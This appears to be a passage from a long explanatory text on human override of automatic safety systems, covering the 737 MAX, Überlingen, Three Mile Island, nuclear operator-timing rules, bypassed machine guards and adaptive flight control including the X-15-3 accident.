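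MCAS activated about 25 times in the last six and a half minutes of the Lion Air flight. The captain countered it with the trim switch and kept the aircraft roughly level. This was laborious, because MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.27° a second, while the recorded settings from one exchange suggest the captain's switch moved it only 0.2° a second. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim he had been using. The first officer pressed the switch for one to four seconds at a time, while MCAS activated for up to eight. Within a minute the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where zero is fully nose-down. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, but the nose did not come up.

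The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had survived the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the motor. When he restored it, the nose dropped again, so he switched the motor off and used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. This supports the claim that people can handle what the designers did not expect. But the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, far longer than three seconds.

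The captain did not record the stabiliser problem or his use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log, and the switches were back in their normal position after the landing. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same fault and no sign that anyone had needed to override it.

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told crews to counter the nose-down movement with the trim switches and, if necessary, disconnect the motor and use the wheel, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The Ethiopian crew disconnected the motor after MCAS had activated twice, without first reversing all of the nose-down movement, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. At high speed, the force of the air on a badly trimmed stabiliser can make the wheel too stiff to turn. A summary of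 the cockpit recording in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes both pilots straining to turn it and failing. The electric trim worked again shortly before the crash, which suggests that the crew had restored its power, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Investigators disagreed about what this showed. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report called the dive "unrecoverable" and blamed Boeing alone, and American and French investigators harshly criticised that report. The Americans argued that a crew following the procedure would have used the electric trim first to reduce the forces. They may be right about the procedure, but an override is weak protection if it works only when the pilots take two steps in the correct order before the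 aircraft gains too much speed.

Boeing redesigned MCAS instead of relying on better pilots. In a statement quoted by World of Aviation, Boeing said MCAS would compare both sensors. Boeing also limited MCAS so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units exchange signals and select opposite manoeuvres, and a recorded voice in each cockpit announces "climb" or "descend". The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, describes the sequence of events.

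1. At 21:34:42, with both aircraft at about 36,000 feet, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. Seven seconds later the air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend.
3. At 21:34:56 TCAS announced "descend" in the 757 and "climb" in the Tupolev. The 757's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend. One of its pilots pointed out the "climb" command, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
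4. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.
5. At 21:35:19 the 757's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS command.
6. At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, both still descending.

Either plan might have prevented the collision on its own. The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the 757 stayed level, although he gave the instruction too late to guarantee the prescribed separation. TCAS would have sent the Tupolev up and the 757 down. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

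The controller was best placed to see the wider traffic, but he did not know that TCAS had told the 757 to descend. TCAS commands did not appear on his screen, and the 757's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the impact. He was also working alone because his colleague was resting, a night-time practice that BFU found the company's management had tolerated for years. He had almost no time to intervene, and he did not see what the equipment had missed.

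The Tupolev's crew still had to choose between two commands, and the rules did not clearly settle which to follow. BFU found the international regulations and the manufacturer's and operators' instructions incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), in *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US regulations already told pilots to follow TCAS. He also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 between two aircraft carrying 677 people. A trainee controller had given one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS, but the pilots saw each other and avoided a crash. The conflict at Überlingen was therefore foreseeable, and regulators had seventeen months to establish a clear order of priority.

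The German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, wrote that once TCAS issues a command, the only procedure allowed is to follow it. International rules now require this too, unless the manoeuvre would itself endanger the aircraft. A pilot may have good reasons to do something else, but TCAS coordinates two aircraft, and a pilot who departs from its command can fly into the path of a crew who are obeying theirs. A pilot cannot judge the manoeuvre well without knowing what the other crew will do.

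### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft manufacturers have to decide in advance whether the pilot or the computers have final control when a pilot flies towards the edge of the *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and, in normal operation, keep the aircraft within set limits. If the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, the wing gets close to its maximum lift but does not stall. The computers also limit the bank angle to 67° and the load to 2.5 times gravity. If enough sensors or computers fail, some or all of these limits stop applying.

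Boeing's 777 and 787 also have computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limits the computers set. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit.

Airbus reasons that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead has no time to feel for the edge of a stall. With a hard limit, the pilot can immediately pull back fully and get nearly all the available performance. Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In some emergencies the pilot may need to damage the aircraft to save it, and only the pilot will know when.

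Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet in 1985 after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times gravity, and the aircraft landed badly damaged. A limit of 2.5 times gravity might have made the recovery impossible. But a limit on the bank angle might have prevented the roll that began the dive, so the case also supports Airbus's approach.

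Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor readings. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack readings triggered the protection on a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia, even though the aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than a hundred people, and at first the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect.

The 737 MAX is a poor test of Boeing's philosophy because MCAS departed from it. Boeing removed the pilots' ability to stop a nose-down movement with the control column and did not tell them.

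Whether pilots should be able to override a limit probably depends on the limit. A pilot gains almost nothing by stalling, so a hard limit on the angle of attack does little harm as long as the sensors are right. Exceeding the load limit may bend the wings, but an aircraft can survive that, and a crew about to hit the ground should be able to exceed it.

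## How well people perform the override

A pilot who can exceed a limit must still notice the danger, understand it and act correctly, perhaps within seconds. So must a reactor operator or a machinist near a stop button. Automation makes this harder in one respect, because people get little practice at work that a machine normally does.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. She was a psychologist at University College London, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

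1. Designers think of operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
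3. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often.
4. Operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant as well. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Somebody who has to take over suddenly must decide with very little information.
5. Automation usually needs a human replacement when something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, and has less.

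Monitoring the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm therefore has to monitor the automation, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

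Operators can have almost no practice at taking over manually. If a plant needs a manual takeover once in ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew can expect one takeover in fifty years, which is longer than a career.

Feedback devices can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. At 60 °C the heated tank normally loses 0.2 °C a minute, and its heater can add 1.2 °C. If a leak lets in enough cold water to cool the tank by another 0.9 °C a minute, the thermostat runs the heater for 92% of the time instead of 17%. The temperature reading stays normal until the leak gets a little worse, and then it falls even with the heater fully on. A display of the heater's running time would reveal the leak much earlier. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor such unusual changes and to fail obviously.

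Bainbridge's five-page paper contains few numbers. She acknowledges that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Lack of practice should therefore be worst in the most reliable systems, which may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

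### Experiments with failing automation

A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given task or took over a later stage of the work. The four stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the measured result. This correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means the result rose with more automation.

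| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and worsened performance when it broke down, as Bainbridge would have expected. But of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, only five found a decline with more automation. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so an average of −0.34 does not measure how much worse people performed.

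The researchers suspected that the harm begins when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action, because people who no longer choose lose track of what is going on. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of them measured such performance.

Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments were a reasonable selection, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a really complex system. Research on partly automated cars is also divided, which is why Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies had reported an unsuitable level of mental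 workload with the automation on, while others had found about the same level as in manual driving. The experiments therefore support the direction of Bainbridge's argument better than they support any estimate of the effect's size.

### Three Mile Island

Operators can also override automation that is working correctly, as they did on 28 March 1979 at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

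1. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds.
2. The relief valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the electrical signal to open it had ended.
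3. About two minutes after the start, the low pressure automatically started pumps that injected emergency cooling water.
4. The operators watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the circuit's pressure and normally contains some steam. The level was rising, and their training had taught them never to let this tank fill completely. They concluded that the circuit held too much water, and within a few minutes they had stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other.
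5. The circuit was in fact losing water. The level rose because water was flowing through the pressuriser to the open valve, and because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into it. More than two hours passed before somebody closed a second valve behind the stuck one. About half of the reactor core melted.

If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the pumps running, the plant would probably have suffered little damage. They reasonably relied on an instrument that was normally a good guide to how much water the circuit held, but no instrument measured the level in the reactor itself. More practice of the same kind would not have helped, because their training had directed their attention to the pressuriser. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, but they were running at low power and found the open valve in about twenty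 minutes. No warning based on that event reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The Three Mile Island accident is strong evidence for displays that show the condition itself, such as the position of a valve, instead of the command that should have produced it. It also supports *symptom-based* emergency procedures, in which operators respond to conditions such as low pressure or water close to boiling without first having to identify the fault. The operators could have kept the water flowing without knowing that the valve was stuck open.

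### Thirty minutes without help

Nuclear regulators deal with early mistakes by limiting which human actions a designer may count on to show that a plant is safe. Safety analysts call this giving *credit* for an action. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out the British rule that a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Protection against faults that develop faster than this should start automatically.

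ONR measures time from when the control room receives an indication that safety action is needed. The analyst estimates how long the operators need to understand the situation and counts no action taken before that time or before 30 minutes, whichever is later. Suppose cooling must start within 45 minutes, and the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the problem and 8 to start the cooling. They would probably finish in 20 minutes, but the analyst assumes 38 (30 plus 8), which leaves a margin of 7. If cooling had to start within 35 minutes, the designer would have to automate it, even though a good crew would usually manage in time.

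| Organisation | Period without credit | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 30 minutes | Indication to the operator |
| Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association | 30 minutes | The event that begins the accident |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (example values) | 30 minutes in the control room, 60 elsewhere in the plant | Not fixed in the passage that gives the values |

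American engineers have used similar criteria for decades. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 standard that gave simple timing requirements for choosing between operators and automatic protection early in a design. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specified times that a design had to meet before it could rely on operators' actions. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating the time manual actions require.

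The 30-minute figure is partly a convention. ONR acknowledges that it is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need, because that would vary by event and plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators cut back the cooling water within the first few minutes. The Lion Air crew who survived the 737 MAX fault also needed nearly four minutes to understand it.

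ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already paying attention, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. The tank is similar. If an alarm sounds at 80 °C, a householder has about 17 minutes to switch off the heater before the water reaches 95 °C. That is plenty of time for somebody standing beside the switch, but the alarm does not help if nobody is at home.

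### Whether to remove people

Estimates suggest that people fail more often than automatic safety controls, which is one reason to consider taking people out of the loop altogether. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a 1982 assessment in which the US regulator's staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The operator figures may be optimistic, because Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers one failure in ten typical for an operator responding to an alarm.

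A person can still make good automation better. If an operator starts the safety action whenever the automation does not, and the two fail independently, both fail only once in a million demands (0.0001 × 0.01). The benefit disappears if the operator can also cancel a correct action. Let *w* be the chance that the operator wrongly cancels it. The total chance of failure is then about

0.000001 + *w*,

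which is worse than the automation alone if *w* is more than about 1 in 10,000. Nobody could expect such reliability from people under stress. ONR's guidance follows the same logic. Operators may start a safety system early, and they may step in if it fails. They should not be able to disable or weaken a working system while the signal that demands it continues. A control system built on this principle would have prevented the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting back the water as long as the signal lasted.

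The two manual trips at Salem Unit 1 show the value of having operators who can step in. The second time, they acted within about half a minute after the automatic breakers failed. The reactor was at low power, so a longer delay might have done little harm, but the plant relied on the same breakers at full power.

A more serious case occurred at Davis-Besse in June 1985, when the plant lost its main water supply to the steam generators. An operator tried to start the auxiliary supply by hand but pressed two wrong buttons, which shut it off from both generators. The auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and tripped, and the valves did not reopen when the crew corrected the mistake. Staff hurried to the equipment, opened the valves and restarted the pumps by hand, and restored the water before the core was damaged. No automatic system at the plant could have fixed these failures once they had happened,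 but supporters of full automation can also cite this case, because the valves would not have closed without the operator's error.

People seem most useful when a problem is unforeseen and there is time to think. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Some military aircraft now have automatic ground-collision avoidance because these emergencies can also develop within seconds.

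Training and procedures can make a successful override more likely in slower events. The NRC closed its study in 2000 without a new rule on operator actions, because plants had meanwhile introduced better training, their own simulators and symptom-based procedures. NRC staff judged that these measures dealt with the concern, but that judgment is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors.

### Why people bypass safeguards

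Reactor operators rarely face the decision to override a safety system, but some factory workers face it every day. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied this for Germany's accident insurers in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, using 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed 37% of the safeguards on machines in metalworking firms. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, divide this into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily.

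The 37% figure is an average of people's estimates, not a count of safeguards. Companies' safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. A press statement on the website of DGUV, the accident insurers' association, gives the figure as 37% of *machines* rather than safeguards.

A second part of the survey examined 202 actual cases of bypassing, most of which inspectors had found during factory visits. In these cases, 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main explanation. When the 940 respondents explained in their own words why people bypass safeguards, 43% of their answers concerned saving time or producing more. Lüken and colleagues add that operators considerably underestimated the extra danger. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without a bypass. For example, a worker may have to watch the cutting tool to set it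 up, but the machine runs only with an opaque door closed.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, and 39.6% in wood and metal firms. These results do not establish whether bypassing has declined since 2006, because they measure the share of machines with a bypass, not the share of safeguards bypassed. If every machine had three safeguards and workers bypassed 37% of them at random, 75% of machines would have at least one bypass. The respondents were also different people, and DGUV recruited some of them through social media.

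Managers' attitudes appear to influence bypassing. In DGUV's survey, respondents whose managers tolerated it estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. These respondents were also about twice as likely to report that a bypass had led to an accident (36.8% compared with 17.9%). This does not prove that tolerance causes accidents, because firms with badly designed machines may have both more tolerance and more accidents. In addition, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass a safeguard, which suggests that stricter discipline for machine operators would not be enough to prevent bypassing.

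About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. Only 15% said this of light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices, which get in the way less. Respondents most often linked bypassing with troubleshooting, followed by setting up the machine. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much of the problem to machines that provide no safe way of doing these jobs. A designer can provide one by adding a setup mode in which the machine runs slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a switch. The worker can then see the tool and has less reason to disable the door switch, which still protects everyone during normal production.

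## Controllers that adjust their own settings

Some controllers change their own settings while they run, instead of relying on a worker to switch between modes. Aircraft designers had an early need for them. According to Hovakimyan, a control engineer at the University of Illinois, autopilots of the early 1950s had to work over a wide range of altitudes and speeds, and a controller with a fixed gain was not enough. A *gain* is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds to what it measures. Thin air pushes less on a tail surface, so a gain that suits low altitude is too low at high altitude.

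### Four sources of a setting

| Type of controller | Where the settings come from | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feedback | An engineer chooses them once | The same gain at all times |
| Gain scheduling | The controller looks them up in a table | One gain for a full tank, another for a half-full one |
| Adaptive control | A fixed rule recalculates them during operation | The gain changes as the insulation wears out |
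| Learned control | Training on data, or trial and error | A network trained on a year of temperature records |

Gain scheduling is close to fixed feedback, because an engineer can test every row of its table of settings and the changes between rows. But the table covers only conditions that someone foresaw and a sensor can measure. A schedule cannot correct for worn insulation, for example, because no sensor is fitted to measure it.

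An adaptive controller adjusts its gain according to how the water responds. Ashby's Homeostat also changed its own settings, although it picked them at random. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that aircraft already used gain scheduling, but that nobody had deployed truly adaptive flight control commercially.

### One adaptive gain

Suppose that the tank gets a heater with adjustable power. Let *x* be the water's temperature above a 20 °C room, and let *u* be the heating rate, which can be anything from 0 to 1.2 °C a minute. At 60 °C the tank loses 0.2 °C a minute, so the loss is 0.005*x*. A fixed controller could use the rule

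*u* = 0.8 − *kx*, with *k* = 0.015.

The heater's output starts at 0.8 °C a minute in cold water and falls to 0.2 °C a minute at 60 °C, just enough to replace the heat lost. If the insulation falls off and the heat loss doubles, the same rule keeps the water at only 52 °C.

*Model-reference adaptive control* corrects this by changing *k*:

1. A *reference model* calculates how a tank with the right gain would behave. Its temperature above the room, *m*, changes by 0.8 − 0.02*m* a minute and settles at 40 °C.
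2. The controller subtracts this from the measured value to get the error, *e* = *x* − *m*.
3. It changes *k* at the rate γ*ex*, where γ sets the speed of adaptation.
4. It sets the heater with the new *k*, and the cycle repeats.

When the water is too cold, *e* is negative, so *k* falls and the heater supplies more power. With the insulation gone, *k* settles at 0.010 and the water returns to 60 °C.

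It isn't obvious that this settles down, because a wrong gain causes an error and the error in turn changes the gain. The standard argument uses a combined measure of both. Let *g* be the difference between *k* and its right value. The equations for the tank and the model give

rate of change of *e* = −0.02*e* − *gx*.

Now define *V* = *e*² + *g*²/γ. Its rate of change is

2*e*(−0.02*e* − *gx*) + 2*g*(γ*ex*)/γ = −0.04*e*².

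The designer chose the update rule so that the terms containing *gx* cancel. *V* therefore never grows, and it shrinks whenever there is an error. Engineers call *V* a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Lavretsky's lecture course *Adaptive Control* (2024) covers Lyapunov's method before applying it to controllers of this kind. The course also includes Barbalat's lemma, which proves the last step here, that the error tends to zero.

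The guarantee can allow large errors. Suppose γ is 6.25 × 10⁻⁸, in units of degrees and minutes, which is small enough to avoid much overshoot. When the insulation falls off, *g* is 0.005 and *V* is 400, so the error is guaranteed only to stay within 20 °C, whereas the fixed controller would have been off by 8 °C. Also, *k* may never reach its right value, because *x* is zero when the tank is at room temperature, and the update rule then changes nothing.

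The argument also assumes that the tank obeys the equation exactly, with no delay between heating the water and measuring it. The heat loss must stay constant or change slowly, the heater must be able to deliver the power that the rule requires, and the sensor must be accurate. The engineer must also know that more power warms the water, because if the heater's control were reversed, the update rule would move *k* the wrong way. Unlike the Homeostat, this controller cannot recover from such a reversal.

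### When the model leaves something out

The tank's equation leaves out the time heat takes to reach the sensor, so it predicts no oscillation at any value of *k*. With a delay of five minutes, small temperature swings start to grow once *k* exceeds about 0.32, roughly 21 times the value for an insulated tank. No engineer would set *k* that high, but an update rule might raise it that far on its own.

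Suppose the household goes on holiday and sets the target to room temperature, but the sensor reads 1 °C low. The heater responds to the apparent shortfall, and the reading settles 0.25 °C below the target. The measured *x* and the error are then both −0.25, so their product is positive and *k* rises. A higher *k* brings the reading closer to the target but never all the way, so *k* keeps rising. The tank responds so slowly that this would take thousands of years to cause trouble, but in faster equipment it can cause trouble while someone is using it.

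*Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) investigated this weakness in a wide class of adaptive controllers, using mathematical analysis and simulations. In its best-known example, the designer models a process with a time constant of one second, and the right gain is 1. The real process also has a much faster part that the model omits. With a fixed gain, the system is stable until the gain exceeds 17. An adaptive controller exceeds this limit if the command contains a small oscillation of about two and a half cycles a second. At that frequency, the output lags half a cycle behind the controller's signal and the process cannot follow the reference model, so the error persists and the update rule keeps raising the gain until the system becomes unstable.

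Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, traced the problem to two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations, which can produce an unlimited effect from a bounded input. When they published this work in a journal (1985), the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

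One remedy is to limit the gains. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used a version called projection, which stops a gain at a boundary. While the gain stays there, the controller behaves like a fixed one, so engineers can use what they know about fixed controllers to prove that the system remains stable. The paper's proof covers linear, unchanging processes in which sensors can measure every relevant variable.

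Another remedy is a *dead zone*, which stops adaptation while the error is small. A dead zone of 0.5 °C would have stopped the holiday drift at once. But the controller then leaves small errors uncorrected, and the designer has to know in advance how large the sensor's errors can be. Researchers had the basic theory of such remedies in the early 1980s, but according to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, calculating practically useful safety margins from it remained an open problem.

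### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft launched from a B-52 bomber. NASA and the US Air Force flew three of them on 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Two had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the controller worked. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into a desired rotation, and the controller acted on the difference between this and the aircraft's actual rotation. To keep the difference small, the controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability. If the oscillation grew past a preset size, it lowered the gain again. This method was older than the update rule for the tank and had no stability proof.

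The MH-96 gave nearly the same response at almost all flight conditions, and its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots liked it, according to *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025). But it often drove the control surfaces as fast as they could move, and it produced sustained oscillations in flight. NASA also found that the pilot's commands sometimes lowered the gain at bad moments, and that too high a gain had led to growing motions of the aircraft.

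On 15 November 1967 X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

1. At 10:30:07 the B-52 released the aircraft at 45,000 feet, and Adams started the rocket engine.
2. A minute later, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc. This disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.
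3. Adams reported warning lights for a computer and the instruments. In a planned manoeuvre to rock the wings, the aircraft banked too far and began a slow drift to the right.
4. At 10:33:05, just after the top of the climb, he switched to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. The drift continued, and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.
5. At 10:34:30 the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep dive, upside down.
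6. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces between their limits at their maximum speed, 26° a second.
7. At 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up.

The electrical disturbance started the emergency. Managers had not required environmental tests for the experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues concluded that Adams had no reliable control while the arcing lasted. The ground controller had signs of trouble within about a minute of launch but kept telling Adams he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it.

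Investigators disagree more about the pilot. According to NASA's history of the accident, the official board found that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, although his instruments were working accurately. Barshi and colleagues call the role of vertigo speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the powered climb or the experiments, but this doesn't rule it out in the minute before the spin. They also point out that his main attitude display had two modes. His stick movements after the switch to direct control would have made sense in the usual mode, but he had selected the other one. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise blame some of his decisions on failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments.

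The adaptive controller did not cause the arcing or the drift, but its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft after the spin had ended. The controller's gain peaks in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. As the aircraft dives into denser air, the same gain becomes far too high. Barshi and colleagues say engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. This override relied on Adams remembering to do it when he took direct control, but he was overloaded and appears to have forgotten.

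In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. To represent the electrical disturbance, they reduced the effect of the right-hand tail surface by 80% after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, entered a spin near the top of its climb and developed the oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking, and the simulated aircraft never came out of the spin.

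They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combines a gain schedule with an adaptive part and allows for the limits of the control surfaces. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They concluded that all of the X-15's flights would have ended safely with such a controller. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulation had no pilot looking at a misleading display, and an 80% loss on one surface is only a guess at what the arcing did. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) wrote more cautiously in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* that the interaction between aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

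*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. So few crews have flown with adaptive control that this record is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

### Testing settings that will change

Engineers usually judge a fixed controller by its *margins*. For the tank with a five-minute delay and a *k* of 0.015, the gain could rise 21-fold, or the delay could grow to more than two hours, before the temperature became unstable. These margins are comfortable, but they apply only to that value of *k*. At 0.2, the gain could rise by only about 60%, or the delay by three minutes.

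An adaptive controller's gains depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on, so the settings in a test may never occur again in use. A controller with ten gains, each of which can take twenty noticeably different values, has about ten trillion possible combinations, compared with thirty for a gain schedule with thirty rows.

Checking every combination of settings would still not be enough. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) explains that once the gains have settled, the controller behaves like a fixed one and the usual margins apply. While the gains are changing, those margins do not apply, and a system can become unstable even if each setting it passes through would be stable on its own. The gains change most during demanding manoeuvres, when a pilot most needs those margins. Dydek called the lack of suitable margins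 the chief practical obstacle to using adaptive controllers in aircraft. He proposed a way to calculate them numerically, though any such calculation depends on a model of the aircraft.

The rules for approving aircraft make this harder. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, written for NASA by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), reviews the main types of adaptive and intelligent algorithm and the obstacles to certifying each. Civil certification is based on the assumption that engineers can completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before the system enters service. In an adaptive controller, they can do this for the update rule, which is ordinary software, but not for every gain the rule will produce. An FAA research report studied the same problem under DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, and its previous edition. The report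 examined requirements and did not set policy.

Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting what the adaptive part does. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combined a scheduled controller, which provides most of the control, with an adaptive part that corrects the schedule's errors. They proved that the system's variables stay within bounds if the commands change slowly enough. That condition may well fail in an emergency, when a pilot moves the stick abruptly.

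### Limits, fixed settings and separate protection

For the tank, limits on the gain are more useful than the stability argument. If *k* can move only between 0.009 and 0.05, an insulated tank settles at its hottest when *k* is at the lower limit. That temperature is 77 °C, about 57 °C (0.8/0.014) above the room. A tank that starts below 77 °C therefore cannot reach the 80 °C limit, no matter how the update rule moves *k* between its limits, provided that the sensor is right and the tank loses heat at least as fast as it does with its insulation on. The upper limit is also far below 0.32, the gain at which a delay causes trouble. An engineer can check all this without knowing the update rule.

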